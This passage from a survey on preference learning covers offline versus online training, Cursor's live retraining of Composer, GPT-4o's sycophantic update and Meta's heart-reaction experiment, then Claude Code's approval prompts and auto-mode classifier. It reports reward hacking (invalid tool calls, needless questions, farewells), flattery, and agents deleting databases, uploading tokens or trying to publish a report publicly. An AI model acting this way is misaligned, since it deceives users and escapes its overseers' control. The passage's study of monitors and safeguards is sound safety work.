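| The policies are too small | Increase them from 770 million to as many as 11 billion parameters | The gap narrowed slowly |

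The first result fits poorly with the theory of coverage. The shuffled data contained exactly the same answers and labels as the online run, but most of the benefit disappeared when their order changed. Order seems to matter because an online policy learns from answers that it might currently write. After shuffling, it sees some answers from late in the online run too early and some from the start too late. Coverage did matter in the fourth test, where the policies learned only from winning answers and shuffled online data worked about as well as online training. How much coverage explains therefore depends on the training method.

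Moderate shuffling did no harm, so labels from human raters can be slightly out of date. Offline training worked better when at least one answer in each pair came from the starting model. Pairs in which both answers came from more advanced policies were much less useful, even when one answer was clearly better.

Tang and colleagues also tracked how well the preference model that guided online training agreed with the stand-in for human raters. Its accuracy fell as the policy moved away from the original data. Although new answers had helped the policy, correcting the preference model would have required new labels.

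*CroCo* (2026) reports a case where this may have cancelled out the whole benefit. The researchers compared offline and online DPO, using the same ready-made reward model to score the answers in both. The offline version improved by about 0.6 on their measure within 200 steps and stayed there. The online version never moved more than about 0.2 from where it began. They attribute this to a feedback loop in which the policy keeps finding answers that the reward model overrates and then learns from those scores. In offline training, the reward model labels the data only once, so the policy has no further chance to exploit it. This is a single comparison, but it suggests that repeating the training without also renewing the human judgements is risky.

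### What the theory proves

Mathematicians have tried to establish when collecting labels repeatedly is guaranteed to help. Xiong and colleagues proved three main results about a policy that receives a reward for good answers and a penalty for moving away from the starting model.

In the first result, the learner has a fixed set of labels. A cautious learner, which lowers its reward estimate wherever the labels leave it uncertain, comes close to the best policy if the labels cover the answers that policy would give. If coverage is poor, the guarantee is weak. In the second result, the learner starts with a fixed set that has reasonable coverage and adds new labels in rounds, comparing answers from its current policy with answers from a reference policy, such as the starting model. The new labels can only improve coverage.

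The third result needs no existing labels at all. In each round, one policy gives the best answers it can, and a second policy gives answers that differ from them in ways the learner is still uncertain about, without straying too far. After enough rounds, at least one of the policies along the way is close to the best possible. The number of labels required grows roughly as

$$\frac{d^2}{\gamma^2\epsilon^2}$$

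where $\epsilon$ is the acceptable shortfall, $d$ is the number of features of an answer that determine its reward, and $\gamma$ is smaller when people's preferences can be very strong. Halving the shortfall takes four times as many labels, and so does doubling the number of features. The dependence on $\gamma$ may seem odd, but when a choice is nearly certain, seeing it reveals little about how large the difference in reward is. The theorem also does not identify the good policy, so developers still have to find it by testing.

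These results rest on the strong assumptions that people choose according to the Bradley-Terry formula, that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, and that the learner can find the best policy for any given reward. Xiong and colleagues say the analysis extends to more general reward models. Nobody can find the best policy exactly with a neural network, so the researchers used approximations in their experiments. Their repeated methods did better than standard DPO, though a reward model again took the place of people.

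Ye and colleagues dropped the Bradley-Terry assumption and the single reward. Their theory allows circular preferences, where no answer is best, so the aim is a policy that no rival policy can beat more than half the time, again with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. They still assume that the true pattern of preferences is among the candidates the learner considers. Dropping the other assumptions may help in practice. When they trained two versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the same labels, the version that compared answers directly judged 94.8% of reasoning questions correctly, against 87.8% for the version that gave each answer a score. The two were about equal on ordinary chat.

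All of this theory still depends on what the model writes. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), a survey, notes that fresh labels can expose mistakes that a fixed set hides, but that the learner's own output still limits the method. If a model gives a good answer once in a billion attempts, no rater will see it. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, address this by recording which kinds of answer past comparisons have covered and adding a training bonus for those covered least. The bonus is meant to keep the policy from abandoning a promising approach after a few unlucky labels. Their method did better than other online methods in their tests. Their proof relies on the same kind of assumptions, including Bradley-Terry choices and a reward based on known features.

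### The case for a fixed set

Offline learning is simpler. The developer needs no system for sending new answers to raters and, with DPO, no separate reward model. Anyone with the dataset can repeat the training and check the result. An auditor can read the labels, remove those that look wrong and retrain the model to see what changes. The developer also has only one finished model to test before release. Developers who use repeated feedback can test a final version too, if they stop updating the model at release. If the updates continue, each new version is untested, and bad labels can affect a system that people are already using.

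Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Preference Optimization*, argue that researchers may have given up on offline learning too early. Most comparisons that favoured online training used DPO or similar methods, which have faults of their own. They proved one such fault for a starting model that already gives ideal answers to some prompts and poor answers to others. Under fairly mild conditions, any method in the DPO family that improves the poor answers must make the ideal ones worse. This happens because, in the DPO formula, $k_A$ and $k_B$ are both 1 at the start of training, so the prediction for every pair is 50%. Training can nearly always fit the labels better by moving away from that point, even if the model's answers are already as good as they can be.

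Hu and colleagues designed new training objectives, called EXPO, to avoid this fault. On a standard test of 805 questions, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge and an adjustment for long answers, EXPO had a win rate of 20.3% and DPO 16.7%. Without the adjustment, the two were practically equal, at 14.6%. The test compared EXPO only with other offline methods, so it shows that offline learning has room to improve but not that it can match repeated feedback. Hu and colleagues also accept that their objectives could be used in repeated rounds.

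Developers can combine one-time and repeated collection of preference labels. Tang and colleagues point out that offline training on a dataset that developers keep renewing is in effect online training. Their results suggest an easy first step, which is to collect labels on answers from the model about to be trained rather than from another model. Agnihotri and colleagues start with a fixed set of preferences, estimate how reliable the person who gave them was, and use new ratings to correct the result. Their method helped most when the best policy was far from the starting model, because the old labels were least informative there.

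### Better answers and safer operation

These experiments measure which answers a judge prefers. None measures how often a system causes harm in use, or whether people can stop it in time. Bai and colleagues come closest, because their crowdworkers tried to provoke harmful replies, but those conversations took place on a testing interface and the model could only write text.

A win rate is also a poor way to find rare failures. If a model gives a dangerous answer to one prompt in 10,000, a test with 1,000 prompts has about a 90% chance of missing it. Even if one dangerous answer appears, it lowers the win rate by at most a tenth of a percentage point. Preference labels have a similar weakness, because they only rank one answer against another. If both answers contain dangerous instructions, the rater can still prefer the clearer one, and training will make the model more likely to write it.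 To rule out such answers, a developer needs a separate judgement of whether each answer is acceptable and a mechanism that can block those that are not.

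## Models retrained on their users' reactions: Composer and GPT-4o

Repeated human feedback costs less when it comes from people already using the product. Users keep or delete what a model writes, complain in their next message or click a thumbs-up button, and a company can turn these reactions into rewards. Cursor, which makes software for programmers, and OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, have both trained models this way. A reaction usually carries less information than a preference label, because the user has no second answer to compare with the first. People also rely on each version of the model while they judge it, so a bad version can do harm before anyone corrects it.

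### Cursor's five-hour cycle

Cursor started with Tab, a model that suggests a programmer's next edit. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain its reward with a simplified example. A suggestion earns 0.75 if the user accepts it and loses 0.25 if the user rejects it, and showing nothing earns zero. If the user would accept a suggestion with probability $p$, the expected reward for showing it is

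$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

This is positive only when $p$ is above 25%, so the model learns to show nothing when $p$ is lower. The real reward also depends on other things, including the size of the suggestion. The retrained model made 21% fewer suggestions, and the share that users accepted rose by 28%. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, users accepted roughly as many suggestions as before and saw fewer unwanted ones.

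*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how Cursor applies the same approach to Composer, an agent that reads files, edits code and runs commands. Cursor's software records how users respond to the current version. The company condenses billions of tokens (short pieces of text or code) from these sessions into rewards, which it uses to adjust the model's parameters. Cursor then runs tests on the new version, including its own CursorBench, to check that it has not become much worse at anything. If the new version passes, Cursor releases it and uses people's responses to it in the next cycle. Each cycle takes about five hours, whereas Anthropic's crowdworkers in 2022 were given a new model about once a week.

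The speed means that nearly all the feedback concerns the version in training. Reactions are still noisy, so Cursor needs large batches of them to make progress. The company also trains Composer in simulated coding environments, but it finds the computer much easier to simulate than the person using it. Live training avoids that problem by using real users.

Cursor measured the effect with an A/B test, which gives different groups of users different versions at the same time. Composer's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages and waited 10.3% less time for a response. The improvements are modest, and Cursor published no underlying rates or margins of error. The first two measures also closely resemble the user reactions that Composer was trained to produce. An edit with a security flaw counts as a success on the first measure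 as long as nobody notices the flaw.

### Broken tool calls and needless questions

Live training also produced two faults. Composer calls tools to do things such as open a file or run a command. Cursor at first discarded any training example with an invalid call. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because a discarded example could not earn a bad reward. Cursor fixed this by keeping those examples and treating them as failures. Jackson and colleagues do not explain how they found the problem.

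The other fault was that Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, so it could not be penalised for code it hadn't written. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but the reward never penalised further questions, and the rate of edits fell steeply. Staff were monitoring that rate, so they noticed the drop and changed the reward to stabilise it. The simplified reward for Tab also gives zero for doing nothing. That is harmless for Tab, because a programmer who sees no suggestion just keeps typing, but someone who asks an agent to fix a bug still needs it fixed if the agent does nothing.

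Both faults are examples of *reward hacking*, in which a model earns reward without doing what its developers wanted. Jackson and colleagues accept that live training gives a model more opportunities for this, since it can exploit any flaw in how the company collects and scores reactions, but they argue that it is also harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, while people with work to finish will object, so each attempt serves as a "bug report".

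That argument depends on users' objections affecting the reward. Users may well have disliked the broken calls, but Cursor was discarding those examples. Staff found the needless questions through a measurement they had chosen to watch, and engineers then had to decide how often Composer should edit. With frequent feedback, Cursor could release a correction within hours, but people still had to find the fault first.

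Cursor expects feedback to become rarer. When it described the cycle, most sessions were short, and Composer received a reaction within an hour of suggesting an edit. Agents that work in the background may get feedback only every few hours or less often. The company thinks each reaction will be more informative because the user will be judging finished work. Cursor's product page, *Composer*, already advertises version 2.5 for tasks with hundreds of tool calls. A single verdict on such a task gives little information about which calls were mistakes.

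SpaceX has since bought Cursor, as the company announced in August (Cursor, 2026), and Bonifacic (2026) reported in November that the product had become Grok Build. Cursor and SpaceXAI also jointly trained a larger model, Grok 4.5, on trillions of tokens of data that include users' interactions with code and agents, so user behaviour now helps train a general model as well as a specialised one.

### Thumbs-up ratings in GPT-4o's reward

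GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model in April 2025, when about 500 million people used the service each week. OpenAI trained it partly by reinforcement learning, using several rewards, including ones for correct, helpful and safe answers. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that an update that month added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new reward seemed reasonable because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

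The updated model was *sycophantic*, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It also encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. When a user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", the model replied that the idea "has potential" (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*).

OpenAI offered only an "early assessment" of the causes. The update also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and gave it fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thinks the ratings probably added to the shift, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but the company had no evidence of a broad effect. A shorter OpenAI statement from a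 few days earlier, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for The New York Times, give a firmer explanation. They report that OpenAI's teams found training had given too much weight to conversations that users liked. Neither account separates the effect of the ratings from the effect of the other changes.

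Some invented numbers illustrate how a reward that looks harmless can tip the balance. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 0.6 and a flattering one 0.4, while users' ratings give the honest answer 0.5 and the flattering one 0.9. If the ratings have a weight of $w$ and the main signal has the rest, the flattering answer earns more when

$$0.4(1-w) + 0.9w > 0.6(1-w) + 0.5w$$

This is true when $w$ is greater than one third. The honest answer scores higher at a weight of 20% (0.58 to 0.50) but lower at 40% (0.56 to 0.60). A developer who tests a weight of 20% will see no problem, but another change that weakens the main signal can then make the honest answer score lower.

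### Why the checks did not stop the update

Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran offline tests on prepared questions, and the results generally looked good. But none of the tests used to decide on a release tracked sycophancy, and the safety tests that could block a release mostly covered harm by malicious users. In an A/B test, the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that these users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back each day.

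Some of the expert testers who talk to each new model to judge how it behaves felt that this one was slightly off. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in these sessions and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel to discuss the model's sycophancy. In both accounts, the company knew of the testers' doubts and gave more weight to the favourable numbers. OpenAI later called the release "the wrong call".

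OpenAI started releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users complained at once about the flattery, and by Sunday the company had decided the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. Human feedback in the form of public complaints led OpenAI to correct the model within days, after the ratings had helped cause the problem and the A/B test had missed it.

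The withdrawal only returned ChatGPT to a version from late March, which Hill and Valentino-DeVries report was also sycophantic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had complained publicly about the "last couple of" updates. The company kept the March version to preserve gains in mathematics, science and coding.

Some harms develop too slowly to show up in a rating of a single answer. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. These cases extend well beyond the few days of the April update, and the reporting does not establish that training on ratings caused them. But they do show a weakness in the measures OpenAI was using, because some of these people came back every day for many hours, which would count as a success if measured by the number of returning users.

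### Meta's experiment with heart reactions

OpenAI has described what happened but published few numbers. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) report figures from Meta's chatbot, where users can attach a heart to a message, in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*. They trained a reward model on a million past messages to predict which would get a heart, and combined it with reward models for helpfulness and safety trained on expert ratings. They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that differed only in the weight on hearts, with helpfulness weighted at 0.7 and safety at 0.3 in all three. In a live A/B test, each version answered at least a million prompts.

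| Weight on hearts | Change in heart reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

According to the paper's introduction, the 28% gain came "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", but the results show that both scores fell. The gain is also small in absolute terms. Users put a heart on only about one message in a thousand, so 28% more means about 280 extra hearts per million messages. To get them, the developers changed the model's tone for everyone. Its replies became more cheerful, and hearts rose most in role-play, relationship advice and companionship.

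The rise in "bye" is a clear case of reward hacking. People often give a heart as they end a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The reward model learned this association, and the policy learned to say goodbye. In one conversation, the version with the highest weight answered a user's gibberish with a farewell at every turn. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. GPT-4o's testers complained of the opposite, that the model was too eager to keep people talking. Developers who train on reactions therefore cannot assume they know in advance which way the model will go wrong.

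Training on hearts also worked against safety, because users rarely reward a refusal, even a justified one, and so the reward model sometimes scored proper refusals too low. Han and colleagues tried to filter such cases out of the data, but this helped only slightly, and they relied on the separate safety reward to compensate. They suggest that a future system could optimise for hearts only among answers that already score highly for helpfulness, instead of adding the two scores together. Helpfulness would then act as a limit, since no number of hearts could make up for a low helpfulness score, but that score would still come from a reward model.

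### Silence, clicks and eye movements

Only one message in a thousand gets a heart, so developers have to decide how to treat the rest. Han and colleagues counted them all as negative examples, though most users probably never considered giving a heart. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) identifies this lack of definite negatives as one of two basic problems with learning from user behaviour. The other is that the answers people react to are not a representative sample, as the farewells at Meta show. The paper proposes a correction for both problems and reports that it makes reward models more accurate.

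A user's next message can reveal more than a click because it may explain what was wrong. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) looked for such feedback in two large collections of chatbot conversations. They tested whether training on the content of a complaint, such as a request for clarification, worked better than training only on whether the user seemed pleased. Training on the content helped on short questions written for a benchmark but not on longer, more complex ones, which are closer to the work people now give agents.

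*Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) goes further by learning from mouse and eye movements, which users produce without deciding to give feedback. Its reward model needs those movements as input, so developers must show every new round of answers to people. This keeps people involved in each round but brings back some of the delay and cost that reward models were supposed to remove.

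Even so, users' direct reactions can be a better source of reward than a reward model's scores. *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) compared the two in live tests of a video recommendation system. Training on users' behaviour raised watch time by 0.61%, compared with 0.54% for training with a reward model. The difference is small, and longer watch time does not show that users were glad they watched.

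### What release tests can limit

Tests before release limit which versions of a policy reach the public. Like a safety envelope, they are separate from the policy, so a model that has learned to please its users can still fail them. But they apply to whole versions and cannot block a single bad answer after release. They can also miss problems they don't measure. Han and colleagues found a correlation of 0.95 between their reward model's average score on 10,000 prompts and the change in hearts across ten earlier versions of the chatbot. They recommend using the score as a release test, but only alongside checks of helpfulness, accuracy and safety, because by itself it mostly measures a positive tone.

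After the April update, OpenAI began adding tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also promised to treat behavioural problems, including unreliability and deception, as grounds for blocking a release, even when the evidence is a tester's impression and the A/B results look good. It promised an optional trial phase for volunteers and fuller notes on each update's known limitations, and planned to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. These measures address the mistake it made, but a test for sycophancy will not detect other faults that nobody has thought to measure.

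Expert testers can notice such a fault, but they need time. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. At full speed, Cursor could release a new version of Composer every five hours. Jackson and colleagues mention only test suites between training and release, and nobody could get to know a new model well in five hours. A fast cycle can therefore remove expert testing, the only check in which anyone noticed a problem with GPT-4o. Cursor could keep that check by having people examine a sample of versions in depth, but it would then release the others on the basis of automatic tests alone.

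Commercial pressure can also weaken a limit after a company sets it. Fortune (2025) reported at the time of the withdrawal that experts saw no easy fix for sycophancy. OpenAI's next default model, GPT-5, was less flattering, and outside psychiatrists found it better at detecting mental health problems, but some users found it cold. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. A year later, PCWPlus' *Egy korszak véget ér* reported that OpenAI was still working to make ChatGPT contradict its users when they are wrong.

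## Approval prompts in coding agents: Claude Code

Coding agents need a check on individual actions as well as tests before release, because they work directly on a programmer's computer. Claude Code reads and rewrites files, runs shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) and connects to servers, often with the same access as its user.

Programmers can undo most, but not all, of this work. Anthropic keeps an internal log of agent misbehaviour. One agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work) from a shared code repository. Another uploaded an engineer's login token to a computing cluster, and a third tried to change the structure of a live database. Anthropic attributes these cases to overeagerness, meaning that the agents went further than the user intended in trying to finish the job. In a worse case at another company, an agent from Replit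 deleted a live database in July 2025. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, attribute the deletion to settings that gave the agent access to live systems during development work.

The usual safeguard is an *approval prompt*, which asks a person to allow or refuse one action before the agent carries it out. Anthropic's documentation page *Choose a permission mode* describes a Manual mode in which Claude Code reads project files without asking but stops before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. It shows the user the proposed action and waits for the user to allow it, refuse it, or allow it and turn off further prompts of that kind.

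### What the prompts show

As of April 2026, 15 of the 21 agent products that Wang and colleagues reviewed had approval prompts.

| Feature of the prompt | Simpler versions | More elaborate versions |
|---|---|---|
| What the person approves | One command or one call to an outside service | A set of changes to a file, or a whole plan |
| When it appears | Before every action | When an action seems risky or would cross a boundary |
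| Possible answers | Allow or refuse, often with "always allow" | Edit the action first, or send comments back |
| Information | A bare request, or the raw command | An explanation of the risk, or the old and new text side by side |

Some products show little more than a request to allow the action. Claude Code normally shows the raw command, which a programmer can judge but most other people cannot. Most prompts in daily use are for single commands, and these give people the least information, while the most informative displays come with file changes and plans.

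Companies have tried to reduce the number of prompts by adding an "always allow" button, but every click permanently widens what the agent may do, and Wang and colleagues found few products that show users how far the agent's permissions have grown. Another method is a *sandbox*, a closed-off area in which commands cannot reach the rest of the computer or the network. A sandbox is a safety envelope, so commands inside it can run without a prompt. Anthropic reports that sandboxing cut Claude Code's prompts by 84%. A sandbox works only if somebody sets its boundary correctly, which nobody had done in the Replit case.

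Many users had largely stopped reviewing commands before Anthropic offered them an alternative. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), by June 2026 nearly half of active command-line users had written a standing rule that allowed some shell commands. Many of these rules, such as one that allows any Python program, permit almost anything in practice. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts switched off.

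### One dangerous command per session

The same article reports an experiment on whether people notice a dangerous command when they do see a prompt. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research firm for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one approval prompt, and the research firm recorded whether the tester approved it. Approval did no damage, because only the displayed text had changed.

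The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic's classifier, an automated check that can take the user's place, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. Anthropic published five of the counts below, and the other four follow by subtraction.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
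| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The bottom rows show that the testers refused only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier missed. If they had reviewed everything the classifier let through, and had behaved as they did in the study, the share of dangerous commands stopped would have risen from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. This fits *approval fatigue*, in which people who answer many prompts stop reading them closely. But fatigue cannot be the main explanation for the low overall figure, because testers approved about 83% of dangerous commands even early in a session. Some of the decline may also have occurred because the testers who reached 50 prompts were the ones who had clicked through them fastest all along.

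### Reviewing plans instead of actions

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. That figure alone does not show carelessness, because if one command in a thousand were harmful, a perfectly attentive person would approve 99.9%. The figure is worrying because testers in the experiment approved most of the commands they should have refused.

Users treat plans differently, rejecting 39% of them. In plan mode, Claude Code explores the project and proposes changes but normally cannot edit the code until the user approves the plan. The user can approve the plan and let the agent carry it out automatically, approve it but review each edit, or send it back with comments.

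The two rejection rates measure different things, since a user may send back a safe plan to ask for a better design. Still, a user has to read at least some of a plan to request changes to it. A plan arrives before the work begins, covers many actions and explains them in ordinary language. It also sets out what to do, and in Anthropic's earlier data users made most of those decisions themselves and left the details to the agent.

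However, plan review doesn't cover steps that an agent improvises after approval. At Anthropic, when a report once failed to upload to an internal drive, Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. A user who approved a plan to upload the report would have had no reason to expect this. The classifier blocked the attempt, and the user decided what to do next.

### The automated check

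Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced the classifier as a preview on 24 March. In August Anthropic made auto mode the default on its individual and team plans, and by December it was the starting mode for interactive sessions in the terminal and in the code editor VS Code. As of April, Wang and colleagues found no product in which a model checked actions against the user's intentions, and they took this as strong evidence that automation could not yet replace people. Auto mode, which was in preview at the time, makes this kind of check, and their evidence was out of date within months.

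An action can pass through four stages. First, the user's own rules can allow it, refuse it or require a prompt, though auto mode ignores the broadest allow-rules because they would exempt almost any command from the check. Second, reading files and making ordinary edits inside the project folder are allowed, since the user can review those edits later. Third, a language model quickly screens nearly everything else, giving a one-word verdict under instructions to block if in doubt. Fourth, if this filter flags the action, the model examines it again, reasoning before it decides. The model follows written instructions, whereas the blocker in the Atari experiments learned from a person's decisions.

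Anthropic measured both stages of the classifier in March, on 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents and on 52 real overeager ones.

| Stage | Ordinary actions wrongly blocked | Overeager actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Fast filter, then slower check | 0.4% | 17% |

The slower check reduces wrong blocks from about 850 to about 40 in 10,000 actions, but it also allows some dangerous actions that the filter had caught. The 17%, which Anthropic calls "the honest number", is uncertain. Even if the 52 actions were a random sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. They were not a random sample, because Anthropic collected actions that an employee had refused or that someone had flagged afterwards, which leaves out harmful actions that nobody noticed.

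In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had consented to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed set of code changes) has not agreed to a force-push, which overwrites the code's shared history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions, but no change helped enough to justify its drawbacks.

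The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its commands. Anthropic removed the explanations so that they could not sway the classifier toward a bad decision. In its tests, including both kinds of text also made the classifier worse at catching overeager actions. But some commands make sense only alongside earlier results. For example, if an agent cancels a computing job by number, the classifier may be unable to tell whose job it is.

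A blocked action does not normally interrupt the user. The agent learns that the classifier refused it and looks for a safer way. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, the decision passes to a person, which is called *escalation*. Claude Code pauses auto mode and shows approval prompts again until the user approves the action. Escalation therefore needs someone at the keyboard. In March, Claude Code ended unattended runs that reached either threshold. According to Anthropic's later documentation, the agent now carries on working without running the blocked action, so nobody takes over in unattended runs.

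Refusals alone do not show that the classifier prevents harm. Anthropic cites the payroll company Gusto, where about 10% of sessions included a refusal, as evidence that the classifier is "doing real work". But at a wrong-refusal rate of 0.4%, a session of 26 harmless actions has a 10% chance of at least one refusal. Gusto's refusals could therefore be mostly mistakes or mostly correct.

### Harm in real sessions

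To compare the two modes in real use, Anthropic looked at sessions from May and June 2026 that had been flagged by its safety systems and came from accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. A model rated each session from 0 to 10 on how serious the harm was and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a live database. Harm of level 7 or above that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode, and there was a gap between the modes at every level of severity.

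This comparison involves real projects, unlike the experiment with testers, but flagged sessions are not a random sample. Suppose each mode produced 24 seriously harmful sessions, and the safety systems flagged all of them, plus enough harmless ones to bring the total flagged to 381 in manual mode and 1,000 in auto mode. The seriously harmful share of flagged sessions would be 6.3% in manual mode and 2.4% in auto mode, although the amount of harm was the same. These numbers are invented, but Anthropic did not publish the totals that would rule this out. Users also chose their own mode, and people may prefer manual approval for the work most likely to go wrong.

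The experiment avoids that problem, because the testers and the classifier judged the same commands. But it was not fully realistic, because the testers had no files of their own to lose, and a programmer working on a company's live database might read more carefully. Anthropic's article also does not list the commands, so outsiders cannot tell how obvious the dangers were or how closely they matched the classifier's written rules. Even so, real users would have to be more than six times as vigilant as the testers to match the classifier on these commands, which seems unlikely given how many users had already switched the prompts off.

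Anthropic ran or commissioned all of this research and has a commercial interest in the result. It reports that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more pull requests. Anthropic staff told the programmer Simon Willison that almost everyone at the company uses auto mode, which suggests that they believe the findings but does not make them more accurate.

### When the user leaves the limits unstated

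Independent researchers found much higher error rates on a harder test. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tried the automated checks in Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code on 128 tasks, such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files. They deliberately left some of the limits out of the requests. In one task, a user asks the agent to delete outdated experiment files for a range of tickets. Under the answer key, the agent may delete only that user's own files, but this limit is not in the request.

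The researchers then added a sentence to each request that stated the limits, and put the same actions to the checks again.

| Product | Forbidden actions approved | Permitted actions blocked | Forbidden actions approved, limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 19 of 52 (37%) | 8% |
| Codex | 78 of 84 (93%) | 12 of 116 (10%) | 20–26% |
| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 15 of 49 (31%) | 20% |

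With the original requests, none of the three checks blocked forbidden actions significantly more often than permitted ones. The verdicts were also unstable. Claude Code's check approved 10 of 24 actions in one repeat test and 16 of the same 24 in the next. The added sentence also reduced wrong blocks, to 2% or 3% for each product.

These figures are consistent with Anthropic's 89% because they involve a different kind of mistake. The testers saw plainly dangerous commands. In the later study, 132 of the 143 forbidden actions broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. A classifier cannot apply a rule it has not been given, and a more capable model does not solve this. Stronger models made no fewer mistakes in Codex or Qwen Code. In Claude Code, a stronger model cut misses from 10 to 1, but only because it refused to carry out the slower check, and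 the product treats a refusal as a block. Wrong blocks on 224 permitted actions in another set of tasks rose from 23 to 134.

The user does know whose files the request was about. This supports one of Wang and colleagues' main arguments for keeping people involved, which is that some ambiguities come from missing information that no model can supply. An approval prompt gives the user a chance to supply it, but only if the user reads the command and notices the problem. The user can instead supply it once, in a sentence at the start of the task. When the agents themselves received that sentence and repeated the tasks, none proposed a forbidden action in 384 attempts. The share of tasks that Claude Code left in the correct final state rose from 25% to 94%.

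That is an upper limit on what a user could achieve, because Yang and colleagues took the sentences from the answer key. Real users forget limits or state them wrongly. Stating a limit also does not ensure that a check will enforce it. In one test of Codex, the check rated 30 forbidden actions as poorly authorised but only moderately risky, and approved 16 of them, usually on the grounds that the effects were small or reversible.

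### People who do not write code

Evidence from outside programming is more favourable to human reviewers, but still not reassuring. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied 113 people from outside the software industry as they supervised a simulated assistant for a day of emails, travel and purchases. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond the assigned task, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass.

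| How the person supervised | Prompts per person | Overreaching actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Approved every action | 18 | 59.6% |
| Approved only what a model escalated | 10 | 53.9% |
| Wrote rules in advance for four kinds of action | 10.9 | 39.6% |

People asked to approve or block each action blocked far more than the 13.6% in Anthropic's study. The prompts were few and in plain language, and more than a third of the actions were overreaching, so participants had good reason to stay alert. The actions were milder than a dangerous shell command, and some participants may have wanted the lounge pass.

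The second group saw only the 10 actions that a model had escalated, including all 7 overreaching ones, and approved nearly half of those 7. Removing the routine prompts did not make this group stricter. A session of 18 prompts is probably too short to cause much fatigue, so the result is weak evidence about someone who would otherwise face hundreds.

The third group did worst. Participants could set each kind of action, such as spending money or deleting something, to "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. They therefore had to make most decisions during the day, when they approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they saw. Yan added extra participants to this group after the initial random assignment, and its results did not differ reliably from the second group's after statistical correction for multiple comparisons. Still, the result suggests that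 writing general rules in advance works less well than stating the limits of a particular task. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) surveys 21 proposed systems that let users set permissions, compares them with five commercial agents, and finds sizable gaps in usability, transparency and user control.

### High-stakes changes

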